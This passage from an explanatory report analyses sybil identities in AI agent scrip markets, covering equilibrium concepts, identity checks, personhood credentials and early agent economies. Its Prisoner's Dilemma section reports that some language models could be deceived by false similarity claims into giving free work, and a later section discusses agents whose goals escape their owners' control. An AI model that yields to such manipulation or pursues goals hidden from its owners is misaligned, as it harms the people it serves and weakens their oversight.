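A ban on cashing out might not prevent this. An owner could buy code checks with scrip and sell them to outside customers for money. The owner would then want far more services than it could use itself, so its earning ratio would be low and each sybil would be worth more to it. The operator would see no withdrawals, only an unusually large number of requests from one owner or group of accounts.

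## Why does Nash equilibrium fit badly here, and what could replace it?

A Nash equilibrium assumes a fixed list of players and considers only one of them changing strategy at a time. An owner who opens a second account adds a player to the list, and an owner with fifty accounts can change fifty strategies at once. Kash and colleagues raised this objection at the start of their 2009 paper on sybils. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) makes the same point about a user who runs several devices on a network. Each device counts as a separate player, so a Nash equilibrium gives no guarantee against a user who reprograms them all.

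Kash and colleagues worked around the problem by treating each owner's number of sybils as fixed. Each owner remains a single player who chooses only a threshold. This approach shows how a given number of sybils affects a market, but not how many sybils owners will create when they respond to one another.

### What a large owner does to the proofs

The proof that a scrip market has an equilibrium with trade also needs many small, patient agents and a stable distribution of balances. An owner with thousands of copies can upset each of these conditions. (The figures below are inferences from the model's equations.)

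Kash and colleagues assume a market so large that one agent's choice of threshold has almost no effect on anyone else. Suppose instead that one owner controls 2,000 of the 10,000 participants in a market with four units of scrip per participant. If the owner holds 16,000 units instead of 8,000, the other agents' average balance falls from four units to three, and the share of their requests that succeed falls from 80 to 75 percent. Those agents would then want different thresholds, and the owner could account for their reaction before acting.

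Impatience is a problem if copies are short-lived. If a copy has a 10 percent chance of being switched off each period and its balance disappears with it, its patience drops from 0.97 to about 0.87. A benefit then shrinks to 8 percent of its value in about 19 periods instead of 83. A market of such copies would crash at six units of scrip per agent, while the usual illustrative market crashes at just over ten. The problem goes away if the balance returns to a patient owner, who can plan for all the copies together.

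The distribution of balances also takes time to settle after the population changes. Kash and colleagues can ignore this delay because patient agents care little about a brief initial phase. By a rough calculation, the delay lasts dozens of periods when thresholds are above 20. If owners start and stop thousands of copies more often than that, the market may never reach the distribution on which agents base their thresholds.

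*On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (Nag, 2025) shows how much the first condition matters in another kind of market, an exchange where participants report which bundles of goods they want and a mechanism called BRACE calculates prices from all the reports. A single identity gains less and less from a false report as the market grows. Nag proved that the same is true of owners only if even the largest owner's share of identities shrinks towards zero. An owner that keeps, say, 5 percent of the identities can still profit from coordinated false reports however large the market becomes. The proof assumes that prices respond smoothly to changes in the reports and that the owner has some profitable way to shift prices.

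Nag also found that equilibrium becomes impossible when the number of one owner's sybils grows without limit. That result assumes that every sybil keeps receiving at least a fixed amount of some good, which a limited supply cannot provide. A scrip market does not guarantee each sybil a fixed amount, so only the result about shares seems likely to carry over.

### Equilibria that allow for groups

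Game theorists have long tried to allow for players who act together. In a strong Nash equilibrium, which Robert Aumann proposed in 1959, no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. Coalition-proof equilibrium is for players who can talk but cannot make binding agreements, so it disregards any group plan that some members would then break away from. As *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) notes, every strong Nash equilibrium is also coalition-proof.

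A (k, t)-robust equilibrium adds protection against faults. No group of up to k players can gain by deviating, and up to t players who behave arbitrarily cannot harm the others. (The 2009 scrip paper swaps the two letters.) *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008), by Joseph Halpern, who co-developed the scrip model, explains the need for such concepts and criticises Nash equilibrium for ignoring how much computation a strategy takes.

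None of these definitions quite describes an owner with several copies. An owner would make a change of strategy if one copy gained three units of utility and another lost one, but strong Nash equilibrium disregards such a change because one member of the group loses. A stricter concept, t-resilience, takes account of any change that benefits even one member, so it would also count a change in which one copy gained one unit and the other lost three, which no owner would choose. Copies with one owner can also share everything they learn, but the usual definitions assume that members of a group cannot communicate after agreeing on a strategy, a weakness that *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) identifies.

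Kash and colleagues had a more basic objection, that all these concepts require strategies to stay the same when some players collude. In a scrip market, collusion mostly helps everyone, but it also changes what the other players should do.

Suppose a fifth of the agents in the market of 10,000 form groups of ten that pool their scrip. By a rough calculation, the other agents' average balance rises from 4 to about 4.8 units, and the share of their requests that succeed rises from 80 to 83 percent. They also find work more easily, so their best threshold falls by about one unit, and their old strategy is no longer their best reply. Nobody is worse off and trade improves, yet under Kash and colleagues' interpretation of robustness, the market never had an equilibrium.

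Almost any group of agents can gain by pooling its scrip, so no arrangement in which agents keep separate balances is a strong Nash equilibrium.

The objection is weaker when collusion has a small effect. An outsider in this example rarely saves enough to reach its threshold, so it gains almost nothing by lowering that threshold. A version of robustness that allowed for tiny gains could accept the old strategy, and the scrip equilibrium is itself only approximate. But when scrip is plentiful, small reductions in thresholds can end all trade, so allowing for tiny gains would not be safe.

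### Choosing how many players to be

Kash and colleagues left open how to include sybils in a solution concept. In *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023) address this directly with the Sybil extension game, in which each player chooses how many identities to present and what each one does. A player's payoff is the sum of its identities' payoffs, minus a cost c for each identity. If the cost of extra identities is infinite, the game reduces to the ordinary one.

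Their simplest example is a reward R that the operator divides equally among identities. A player with x identities, when the others have y in total, receives

U(x, y) = R × x/(x + y) − c × x.

One more identity increases the player's share of the reward by about R × y/(x + y)² and costs c. The player therefore keeps adding identities until the two are equal. If all n players choose the same number, then y = (n − 1)x, and the condition becomes

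R × (n − 1)x/(nx)² = c, which gives x = R(n − 1)/(cn²).

With R = 10, n = 4 and c = 0.1, the formula gives 18.75 identities per player (in whole numbers, 19 each is an equilibrium). Together the players spend n × c × x = R(n − 1)/n, or 7.5 of the 10 units, on identities, and each still gets a quarter of the reward.

As with credits that can be cashed out, total spending does not depend on the cost of an identity. At c = 0.01 each player makes ten times as many identities, and the group still spends 7.5 units. If identities are free, no equilibrium exists, because every player would always want one more. The waste grows with the number of players, and ten players spend 9 of the 10 units.

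Making identities expensive enough stops the race. If each of the four players has one identity, a second would raise its owner's share of the 10 units from a quarter to two fifths, a gain of 1.5. A fee of 1.5 would therefore keep everyone at one identity, but if it also applied to the first identity, the players would still pay 6 of the 10 units in fees.

### Would a scrip market escape this race?

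An owner's gains level off much sooner in a scrip market than in the reward-sharing game, because the owner wants scrip only for its own purchases. In the market of 10,000 agents with four units each, an owner whose rivals have no sybils would create only one, whether the charge per request is the earlier 0.05 or a tenth of that. In the reward-sharing game, a player whose three rivals have one identity each would make 14 identities at c = 0.1 and about 52 at c = 0.01.

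But this protection depends on the other owners having few sybils. If every owner adds accounts, the effects cancel out, and each owner has the same reason as before to add one more. Kash, Friedman and Halpern did not calculate where this ends, but their formulas allow an estimate for a market of identical owners with fixed thresholds.

Suppose every owner has w accounts and one owner increases its number by 1 percent. Its earning ratio also rises by 1 percent, and the share of time it spends without scrip falls by about m percent, where m is its average balance. With m = 4, for example, a share of 20 percent would fall to 19.2 percent. The extra requests that succeed are worth γ − α each. Setting the gain equal to the cost of the additional accounts gives

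w ≈ m × (share of agents with no scrip) × (γ − α) / c.

In the market with four units each, this comes to 4 × 0.2 × 0.92/0.05, or about 15 accounts per owner. The charges use up about 0.74 per request, nearly all the market's gains from trade. As in the reward-sharing game, a lower charge leads to more accounts but does not reduce the total spent on them.

The earlier remedies, more scrip and an early charge, also work against this race. With a threshold of 8 and six units of scrip per agent, owners in a full race would spend only about 0.11 per request out of a gain of 0.90. In the market with four units each, the first sybil would be worth about 0.18 per request to its owner, so a charge of 0.2 would prevent the race and nobody would pay it. With a charge of 0.05, the race would still happen in that market.

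### Shrinking the reward

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna also looked for a way to share a reward so that nobody wants a second identity, even if identities are free. Their solution reduces the total reward as the number of identities grows.

Suppose the operator sees n identities and pays each of them the same amount. A player who adds one identity receives two payments instead of one, so it gains nothing only if the payment falls by at least half. This must hold for every n. If a single identity receives R, two can receive at most R/2 each, three at most R/4 each, and n identities at most R/2^(n−1) each. The largest total that the operator can pay out is therefore

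r(n) = nR/2^(n−1).

The rule makes using a single identity each player's best choice whatever the others do, but it is expensive. The table compares what players keep under this rule with what they keep after paying for identities in the ordinary reward-sharing game. The reward is 10 and identities are cheap.

| Players | Equal shares per identity, after the cost of identities | Shrinking reward |
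|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The remedy is better for players than the race only in groups of six or fewer. The operator keeps whatever it does not pay out, whereas players may waste what they spend on identities. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna prove that no other sybil-proof rule of this kind pays out more when identities are free. If players know how many real players there are, other rules can come close to paying out the full reward, but in an open market nobody knows that number.

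Another option is to divide the reward according to how much money each player locks up. Splitting a deposit among ten accounts does not change the total, so the rule is sybil-proof, but it favours players with more money.

Shrinking the reward has no obvious counterpart in a scrip market. The rewards are jobs that other agents need done, so withholding them would leave requests unserved. The operator could ask for a deposit in money, but that would favour rich owners in the draw for work.

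### Sybils that act for themselves

In the Sybil extension game, one owner decides what all its identities do. An owner might instead commit to letting each identity act as an independent player. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna suggest that the owner could make this commitment binding by delegating decisions to an AI or to a contract that runs on a blockchain. In their version of the game, every player first commits to a number of sybils. All players and sybils then see how many participants there are, and each acts in its own interest.

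Committing a sybil to compete with its owner can be profitable even where ordinary sybils achieve nothing. The paper's example is a market in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. If a firm divides its output between two names, the total is unchanged and so is its profit. But suppose there are two firms, the profit per unit is 10 minus total output, and one firm sets up a second that competes with it. With two competitors, each produces 10/3 units and earns 11.1. Adding the third reduces each one's output to 2.5 units and its profit to 6.25. The firm that owns two of them now earns 12.5 in total, while its rival's profit has fallen to 6.25.

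The owner gains because the rival sees more competition and cuts its output. But the owner would not stay ahead for long. If sybils cost almost nothing, each firm's best reply is to have one more identity than all its rivals combined, so Mazorra Roig and Della Penna find that a firm facing ten others should commit to eleven identities. They prove that a game can withstand such commitments only if total welfare falls very fast as players join, about as fast as the shrinking reward.

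In a scrip market, agents respond to a competitor who is more eager to work by raising their own thresholds, rather than backing off as the rival firm did. By this reasoning, a large owner would do better to commit its copies to a low threshold. Other agents would then find work more easily and lower their own thresholds, making it easier for the owner's copies to earn scrip when they needed it. An owner with few copies would have too little influence to benefit from this. If scrip is plentiful, a large owner might set the threshold too low and cause a crash.

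### A weaker goal than sybil-proofness

An operator may care less about how many accounts exist than about how well the market works. *On the optimality of Shapley value mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (Mazorra, 2024) formalizes this goal as Sybil welfare invariance. A mechanism has this property if welfare with sybils is always at least as high as it would be if everyone used one identity and bid truthfully. Players may choose any strategy that no other strategy clearly beats, and they do not need to share beliefs about their rivals.

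In the example, a group wants to fund something that only those who pay can use, such as a subscription service. The service costs 1 in total, however many people use it. Under the Shapley value mechanism, everybody bids, and the operator admits the largest set of bidders who each bid at least an equal share of the cost. Each admitted bidder pays that share.

Suppose a service costs 1 to provide, and three people value it at 1.01, 0.32 and 0.32. An equal three-way share would be about 0.33, which is too much for two of them, so the first person pays the whole cost and gains 0.01. If the first person instead enters two bids of 0.25 under different names, the operator sees four bidders and charges each 0.25. The first person then pays 0.50 for two shares and gains 0.51, while the other two pay 0.25 each and gain 0.07. All three are better off than without the sybil, even though the mechanism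 is not sybil-proof.

Mazorra proves that this rule never does worse with sybils than without them. The proof assumes a person gets no benefit from being admitted twice. It applies to any service whose total cost depends only on the number of users and rises by less with each additional user.

A fully sybil-proof rule can also waste much of the service's value here. The best such rule charges each user half the cost when there are two or more, so a person who enters twice pays the whole cost and saves nothing. But if a hundred people each value the service at 49% of its cost, nobody gets it, although together they value it at 49 times its cost. Mazorra measures this loss by adding the cost of the service to the value lost by people without access, then dividing by the lowest possible total. With 100 people, this ratio can reach 50.5 under the sybil-proof rule, compared with at most 5.2 under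 the Shapley rule, with or without sybils.

The scrip market does not meet even this weaker goal, since sybils can lower welfare or stop trade. Mazorra's result depends on sybils helping to pay for the service, whereas a sybil in a scrip market only takes work from others. Still, the goal suits an operator that cannot see who owns each account. To compare two rules for choosing providers, the operator could find the lowest share of requests served under each rule for any plausible number of sybils. It could then use the rule with the higher minimum and accept whatever accounts that rule attracted.

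### Copies that decide alike

So far, each owner has made a separate decision. But many agents may run the same model with similar instructions, so when one changes its strategy, the others probably do too. Nash equilibrium is defined by what one agent would gain by changing its strategy while all the others kept theirs, which may be impossible when the agents are copies.

If the copies have one owner, the simple solution is to treat the owner as the player, since changing the copies' instructions changes how they all behave. Copies with different owners are harder to model because nobody controls them all, but each copy might treat its own decision as evidence of what the others will do.

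*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) turns this idea into an equilibrium concept. It assumes that if one agent changes its strategy, each of the others makes the same change with probability b. A shared strategy is an equilibrium if no agent would gain by changing it under this assumption. This is a Nash equilibrium when b = 0, while at b = 1 the agents are exact copies and choose whichever shared strategy is best for all of them.

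In the scrip model, b = 1 would make scrip unnecessary. A service gives the agent receiving it a benefit of 1 and the agent providing it a loss of 0.08, so exact copies would all do best by serving each other for free. They would need no thresholds, nobody would be refused service for lack of scrip, and a crash could not occur.

In a large market, however, the agents would have to be very similar. Suppose everyone serves for free and each request has 100 providers able to serve it. An agent that stops working saves about 0.08 for every request it makes, and it loses its own service only if all 100 providers also stop. The chance of this is b^100, so the agent keeps working only if b^100 is at least 0.08, which requires b to be at least 0.975. Two agents that only exchange favours with each other would need a b of just 0.08. Kundu and colleagues likewise found that language models cooperated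 much less on the basis of similarity when a game had more than two players.

The idea remains controversial. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of a choice, and one agent's refusal to work does not cause another owner's agent to refuse. Evidential decision theory also counts what a choice reveals about other agents. Kundu and colleagues do not claim to settle the dispute, and present their concept mainly as a description of how language models behave. The concept also has a technical gap, because some games have no such equilibrium when b is between 0 and 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) offers a deeper argument for reasoning from similarity. An agent that expects the world to have a simple description should expect other agents to resemble it, because a world of similar agents takes less information to describe.

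To see how models reason, Kundu and colleagues gave nine of them the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0 to 100 percent. Six of the nine always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, and most switched at 60 to 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent and never at 100 percent.

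Some models would also be easy to deceive. When the researchers told five models that the similarity score came from random dice rolls or coin tosses, only two treated it as noise, and even those two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent. Someone could therefore falsely claim similarity to get free work from other people's agents. The tested models were mostly small, and stronger ones may examine such claims more carefully.

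Deciding alike is also a disadvantage when agents need to do different things. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested pairs of agents running the same model. Shared reasoning helped them make matching choices, but when a game required them to split roles, they tended to pick the same one. The advantages for pairs did not carry over reliably to larger groups. A scrip market may avoid part of this problem. Copies that follow the same threshold rule have different balances, so only some volunteer, and the draw selects one provider from the volunteers.

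### Programs that read each other

Another approach, program equilibrium, avoids the dispute about decision theory. The players are owners who each submit a program, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. The programs are in equilibrium if no owner can gain by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise.

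*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. When both owners submit a program that cooperates only with a copy of itself, each receives 3. An owner who submits anything else makes the other program defect, and can then get at most 1. Cooperation is stable because changing one program's code causes the other program to act differently.

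A program that cooperates only with identical code would not cooperate if a single comment differed. Duclaux and colleagues also describe programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will, however its code is written. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) requires less information, giving each program only a number that measures how different the two programs are. A sensible program cooperates when this number is below some limit.

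These methods allow copies with different owners to cooperate without scrip, but do not guarantee that they will. Duclaux and colleagues note that every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium among programs, so owners might still submit programs that always defect. Each program must also be able to see the code the other is actually running, but companies usually keep their models' weights and instructions secret. Formal proofs about a large language model are also far harder than proofs about a short program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to judge what a piece of code will do, which is more practical but gives up the certainty of a proof.

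Reading code does not solve the sybil problem either. An agent that works free for exact copies of itself would also work free for a thousand accounts that one owner opened with the same program. The agent could not tell from their code whether they had one owner or a thousand.

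## Can identity checks limit how many copies take part?

Identity checks can limit how many accounts a person or firm opens, but not how many copies of an agent run behind those accounts. Even limiting accounts requires information from outside the market, because the names, balances and finished jobs an operator sees can look the same whether a thousand accounts have a thousand owners or one.

### Why the operator needs outside help

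John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that participants cannot, among themselves, prevent one party from taking part under many identities. His example was peer-to-peer storage, where a user keeps a file on several strangers' computers in case one computer fails or its owner cheats. This precaution is useless if one person controls all the computers.

Without a trusted body to vouch for them, two strangers can prove directly that they are separate only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, so a test has to demand a lot of computing, storage or communication. In Douceur's computing test, the tester sends a random number, and the newcomer must find an input that, when combined with that number and run through a scrambling function called a hash, gives an output ending in n zeros. Each additional zero doubles the work of finding an answer, but checking one takes a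 single step.

A computing puzzle used as an identity check has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so anyone with 500 times that participant's computing power can pass as 500 participants. Everyone also has to be tested at the same time. If a puzzle takes one minute and newcomers may join at any time, a single computer can collect 1,440 identities a day by solving one puzzle after another.

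Requiring existing participants to vouch for newcomers does not help much. If a newcomer needs three accounts to vouch for it, an owner with four times the weakest participant's resources can create those three itself and then admit as many accounts as it likes. If participants test newcomers at different times, even a cheat with minimal resources can show a different identity to each group that vouches. If each newcomer needs ten of 10,000 honest participants to vouch for it, the cheat could obtain 1,000 identities. Safety requires participants to have nearly equal resources and to be tested all at the same time, and Douceur concluded that no large system could meet these conditions.

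A scrip market usually has an operator, so this result does not rule out identity checks there. But controlling the ledger does not tell the operator who owns the accounts. The operator has to learn that from a body that knows, such as a government or a bank. Douceur pointed out that many systems implicitly depend on such a body. For example, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on the organisation that allocates them, and an unrelated change in how addresses work can undermine the network's identity checks.

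A scrip market also needs a weaker guarantee than the one Douceur wanted. A cost per identity can limit the number of sybils, even if it doesn't prove that any two accounts have different owners.

### What each check proves

The table compares the main checks. An instance ID is a label for one running copy of an AI system, and an owner credential is a signed statement of who is responsible for an agent.

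| Check | What passing it proves | Limits accounts? | Identifies owners? | Limits running copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic key | The same party controls the account as before | No | No | No |
| Computational puzzle | Somebody spent computing power | By computing power | No | No |
| Deposit | Somebody locked up money | By wealth | No | No |
| Payment card | Somebody can use a valid card | Weakly | Weakly | No |
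| Personhood credential | A real person who has no other credential from that issuer | To a fixed number per person | Separates people without naming them | No |
| Instance ID | Which copy is acting | No | Only if linked to an owner | No, but it can count them |
| Owner credential | Who answers for the agent | If the operator sets a limit per owner | Yes | No |

An account holder who signs messages with a secret cryptographic key proves that whoever opened the account still controls it. But a single program can generate thousands of keys, so two different keys are no evidence of two owners.

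Deposits have an advantage over puzzles because a deposit stays locked for as long as the account exists, while a computer can solve one puzzle after another. This follows from Douceur's point about timing, though he did not discuss deposits. An owner who keeps ten accounts with a $5 deposit on each has $50 locked up the whole time. Rich owners can still afford more accounts than poor ones.

Payment cards and phone numbers are too easy to get in large numbers to limit how many copies take part. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) notes that people can get around card checks with virtual cards, and that phone numbers, email addresses and even hardware security keys are not scarce enough to show that two users are different people.

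A market could instead admit everyone but give new accounts little weight. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that AI agents edit together, starts each identity at a minimum weight and raises that weight only after other agents have reviewed the identity's contributions. This limits what one new identity can do, but the paper acknowledges that thousands of them can outweigh the established agents, because an extra agent identity costs almost nothing. If a new account had a hundredth of an established account's weight, 1,000 new accounts would together have as much weight as ten established ones.

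### Proving that someone is a person

A personhood credential certifies that its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else. The issuer checks the applicant once, perhaps against a passport or a tax number, and gives each person at most one credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a valid credential without showing it. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so neither the websites nor the issuer can trace what the holder does across the internet.

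Adler and colleagues want several issuers because a single one would hold too much data and power. Each person can therefore get only one credential from each issuer, but a market that accepted four issuers could give some people four accounts. A website may also choose to allow more than one account per credential. In their example, the website sets a limit of three and can enforce it without learning which accounts share a credential.

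These credentials limit accounts per person but not copies, because a person can hand an account to any number of agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, argues that proof of personhood cannot simply transfer to agents, because a person has one body, while an agent has none and anyone can duplicate it. The survey suggests basing an agent's uniqueness on a fingerprint of its model, a statement by its operator, or a deposit.

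Fingerprinting the models that agents run would not show an operator how many copies are taking part. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that such a fingerprint, a hash of the model, can group agents that run the same release but cannot tell one instance from another. If 10,000 unrelated owners used ten models between them, the operator would find ten fingerprints.

### Labelling the copies

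In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose labels for individual instances of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one user's chat session. Each label would carry a unique identifier and could link to other information, such as safety tests, past incidents or the instance that created the labelled one. A deployer (a company that runs AI systems for users) could issue the labels and sign them so that others could detect forgeries.

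*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) would give each copied agent its own ID and each sub-agent a verifiable link to its parent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) would similarly link sub-agents' actions to the original agent. An operator could use such links to recognise that the seventeen copies in Arbel and colleagues' internet-repair story share an origin.

The operator could learn little about the number of workers by counting instance IDs. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, a user who asks a chatbot to regenerate its answer creates a new instance. People who run a model on their own hardware have no deployer to give it an ID, and Chan and colleagues think that services should still admit instances without IDs, perhaps with a limit on how much they can do. IDs would also not reduce the number of copies, since a deployer would issue as many as its users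 needed.

### Where the Moltbook figures come from

The earlier figures for Moltbook, 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 owners, come from *Hacking Moltbook* by the security firm Wiz. Moltbook had advertised the number of agents, and Wiz's researchers got the number of owners from the forum's database, which they found exposed to outsiders. They reported the fault on 31 January 2026, and Moltbook's team secured the database within hours.

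Fortune, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* and a report by Reid and colleagues for the Australian government all repeat Wiz's numbers without independently confirming them.

The 17,000 may not be an exact count of people, because Wiz writes of "human owners" in one place and "human accounts" in another, and does not report checking whether each record belonged to a different person. The number of agents per owner also varied widely around the average of 88. If the 1.5 million agents include the 500,000 accounts that Gal Nagli of Wiz reported registering, the other owners averaged about 59 agents each.

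Wiz does not treat the ratio as proof of abuse. It attributes the lack of registration limits to how new such platforms are. Their builders have not yet decided what identity should mean for an agent.

### Why one account per person can be too strict

One person may legitimately run many agents. Suppose the small software company from earlier has forty projects, each with its own agent, and each agent buys code checks as often as an independent one would. These agents are full participants, but a rule of one account per owner would force them to share an account or leave.

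Sharing a balance does no harm, since agents that pool their scrip run out less often. The difficulty is earning enough, and the model supports two different inferences about whether they can. If each agent is usually busy and free to take only 1 percent of requests, at least one of forty agents sharing an account is free for 33 percent of them. The shared account then wins about 33 times as many jobs as a lone agent would, which is nearly enough for forty agents.

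But suppose the agents are identical copies limited by skill, so that all forty can check only the same 1 percent of programs. The shared account then wins no more jobs than one agent would, and it can pay for only about one request in forty. The company would do better to leave, and the market would lose the company's requests and its agents' work. A limit of three accounts per person would help the company only slightly.

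### The case for counting owners

An operator could instead let owners have as many accounts as they like, provided it knows which accounts share an owner. The owner collects the gains from all of them, so the owner has the incentive to add more. Owners are also much harder to duplicate than programs. Arbel and colleagues estimate that starting another instance of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a company.

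If the operator knew who owned each identity, it could repair several of the rules that fail when identities are easy to create. It could give each owner a single credit limit, so that nobody could default under one name and then borrow under another. It could also apply the minimum-token rule to each owner's combined balance.

In the earlier example, 100 colluding agents with different skills passed jobs to one another and won nearly a third of all the work in a market of 10,000 agents. If the operator treated them as one owner with one entry in the draw for jobs, they would win about 0.6 percent. That is less than the 1 percent they would win if each worked honestly for itself, so a single entry is slightly too harsh. An entry with a weight of about 1.6 would give them 1 percent. An operator that saw only 100 separate accounts could not work out this weight.

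Identity checks would also make exclusion last longer. Adler and colleagues note that if a market expels an owner for cheating, a personhood credential can stop that person from returning under a new name. They also suggest that agents with trustworthy owners would volunteer their link to those owners, which would make other traders suspicious of agents without one.

### Why owners can be hard to count

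A personhood credential identifies people, but many owners are firms. A company with 500 employees might borrow 500 credentials, while a founder who works alone has one. An operator that registers companies instead has to find out who controls them, because people already hide their responsibility behind subsidiaries of subsidiaries, as Arbel and colleagues observe. They compare this task with the rules that require banks to identify their customers.

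People can also rent out their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand the account to a bot, to appear wherever a credential can verify an unlimited number of accounts. They recommend limits on use, short expiry dates and repeated checks that the original holder still has the credential.

We can estimate from the scrip model how much an owner would pay for a second identity. In the market with four units per agent, a first sybil is worth about 0.18 of a service for each request its owner makes. If a program makes 1,000 requests a day and each service is worth one cent, the sybil is worth $1.80 a day, or about $650 a year. That might well cover the price of a shell company or a rented credential. A second sybil would be worth at most a few cents a day, so few owners would want more than one unless they could sell their credits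 for money.

Privacy limits what an operator can learn. A public list of every firm's agents would show competitors what the firm was working on. Personhood credentials could avoid this by showing that several agents have the same owner without revealing who the owner is, but someone harmed by an agent needs the owner's name to sue. The credentials also give an owner a different pseudonym in each market, so an owner that leaves one market in debt can start again in another. Some people could not take part at all because they have no official identification. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate of 850 million such people.

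### Agents with goals of their own

Counting owners assumes that an owner's agents act for the owner. Arbel and colleagues argue that this will often be untrue, because an agent's goals come from its training, instructions and circumstances, and no human fully controls or observes them. They use "thin identity" to mean linking an agent to a responsible human, and "thick identity" to mean sorting AI systems into lasting units that each have coherent goals, so that the law can reward or punish the right one.

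Their example is a pair of twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart. The law has to treat them as two people if Betty does not care what happens to Anna, because punishing Anna then does not deter Betty. But if both twins are content whenever either gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one person. Otherwise Anna will take the blame while Betty keeps breaking the law.

The same test works for copies in a scrip market, though this is an inference. If copies don't care which of them earns a unit, they are one owner, even if they have separate accounts. Copies that each keep their earnings and care only about their own tasks are separate owners, even if one person started them all. An operator cannot easily tell which is true, and the person who started the copies would gain by calling them independent, because each independent agent would get an entry in the draw.

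Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, which AI systems would run and identifiable people would own. Each official act would need the company's digital certificate. An AI system in charge of the company's money and computing power would have good reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, so over time each company should behave like a single agent. But one person could own several A-corps, so a scrip market would still have to decide whether to count the companies or the person.

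### How far the standards had got by late 2026

In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether identity systems for agents would work at scale. Several such systems, mostly for payments, had appeared by then or appeared soon after. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists a protocol from Google that keeps a signed record of a user's permission for a purchase, one from OpenAI and Stripe for paying at an online checkout, and one from Visa that authenticates agents to merchants. These can show that an agent has permission to buy something, but not that two agents have different owners.

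*Provable Authority* proposes that each organisation keep one record of what its employees and agents may do, and that every transaction count towards both an individual limit and a combined one. A scrip market could similarly apply a combined credit limit to all of a company's agents.

Chains of agents are still a weak point for identity checks. Suppose the software company's agent hires a helper, which starts a helper of its own. Each helper should have no more authority than the agent before it, and the market should be able to trace the last helper back to the company. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, found no deployed standard for checking such a chain.

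Reid and colleagues recommend combining two checks: at most one basic credential per person, and a visible link from every agent to the person behind it. In August 2026 they found that the technical standards for such credentials were mature, but that there was no widely trusted body to issue the credentials. Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt began issuing free security certificates automatically. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult without a central body that can warn everyone who might rely on it. Designers therefore make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for an agent that runs for months.

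### Which number each rule needs

An operator cannot determine how much scrip to issue from a register of owners alone, even a perfect one. Suppose that 1,000 firms each run ten agents that buy services independently, and the operator aims for 8 units per participant. It should then issue 80,000 units. If it counts owners, it issues only 8,000, or 0.8 per participant, and about 44 percent of requests succeed if each agent keeps its own balance. If it counts accounts, it risks the crash described earlier, since some accounts may be sybils.

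No credential proves that an agent has needs of its own. The volume of requests is still better evidence, and a register of owners makes it more reliable by letting the operator exclude purchases that owners make from themselves.

The money supply depends on the number of real participants, including every copy that buys services for its own purposes. The operator should set selection weight by owner, adding together all the accounts each owner controls and assigning one weight to the total.

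## What have markets of AI agents shown so far?

Researchers have studied markets of AI agents in simulations and in records of real payments. Studies that cover extra identities usually concern fraud in markets that use ordinary money, where a seller takes several names to escape a bad reputation or invent a good one. In Kash and colleagues' model, an agent with sybils commits no fraud. It does every job it wins, and other agents suffer only because they get less work and hold less scrip. Findings about fraud are therefore weak evidence for or against the model's theorems. The same studies are more useful for checking the model's assumptions, such as how requesters are matched with providers and how agents manage their balances.

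### No scrip economy among AI agents so far

A search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which AI agents earned an internal currency by serving other agents and spent it on services from them. Companies may have tried this without publishing the results.

AITRAP, a public platform that opened in October 2026, comes fairly close. Lei and Lei (2026), in *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy*, describe how 22 agents, each running a different language model, earn credits there by adding steps to shared chains of reasoning. The platform creates most of these credits itself, so they record activity more than exchange. One finding still matters for scrip. The platform raised its rewards for two kinds of contribution from 10 credits to 40 and 50, but days later its public rules still listed the old amounts. An agent that worked out its best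 threshold from the published rules of such a market would get it wrong. (The first author runs the platform.)

In *SCARCE*, a simulation by Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026), five coding agents share one computer and bid credits for time on it. Each agent receives all its credits at the start, so it never has to decide whether to work for more. The instructions made bids the main basis for the order in which agents used the computer, but agents running recent models also agreed to take turns, and sometimes gave up a better slot to keep their word. With GLM-5.3, agents formed alliances in 27 percent of rounds if they could remember earlier rounds, and in none if they could not. Smaller models hardly ever made such deals.

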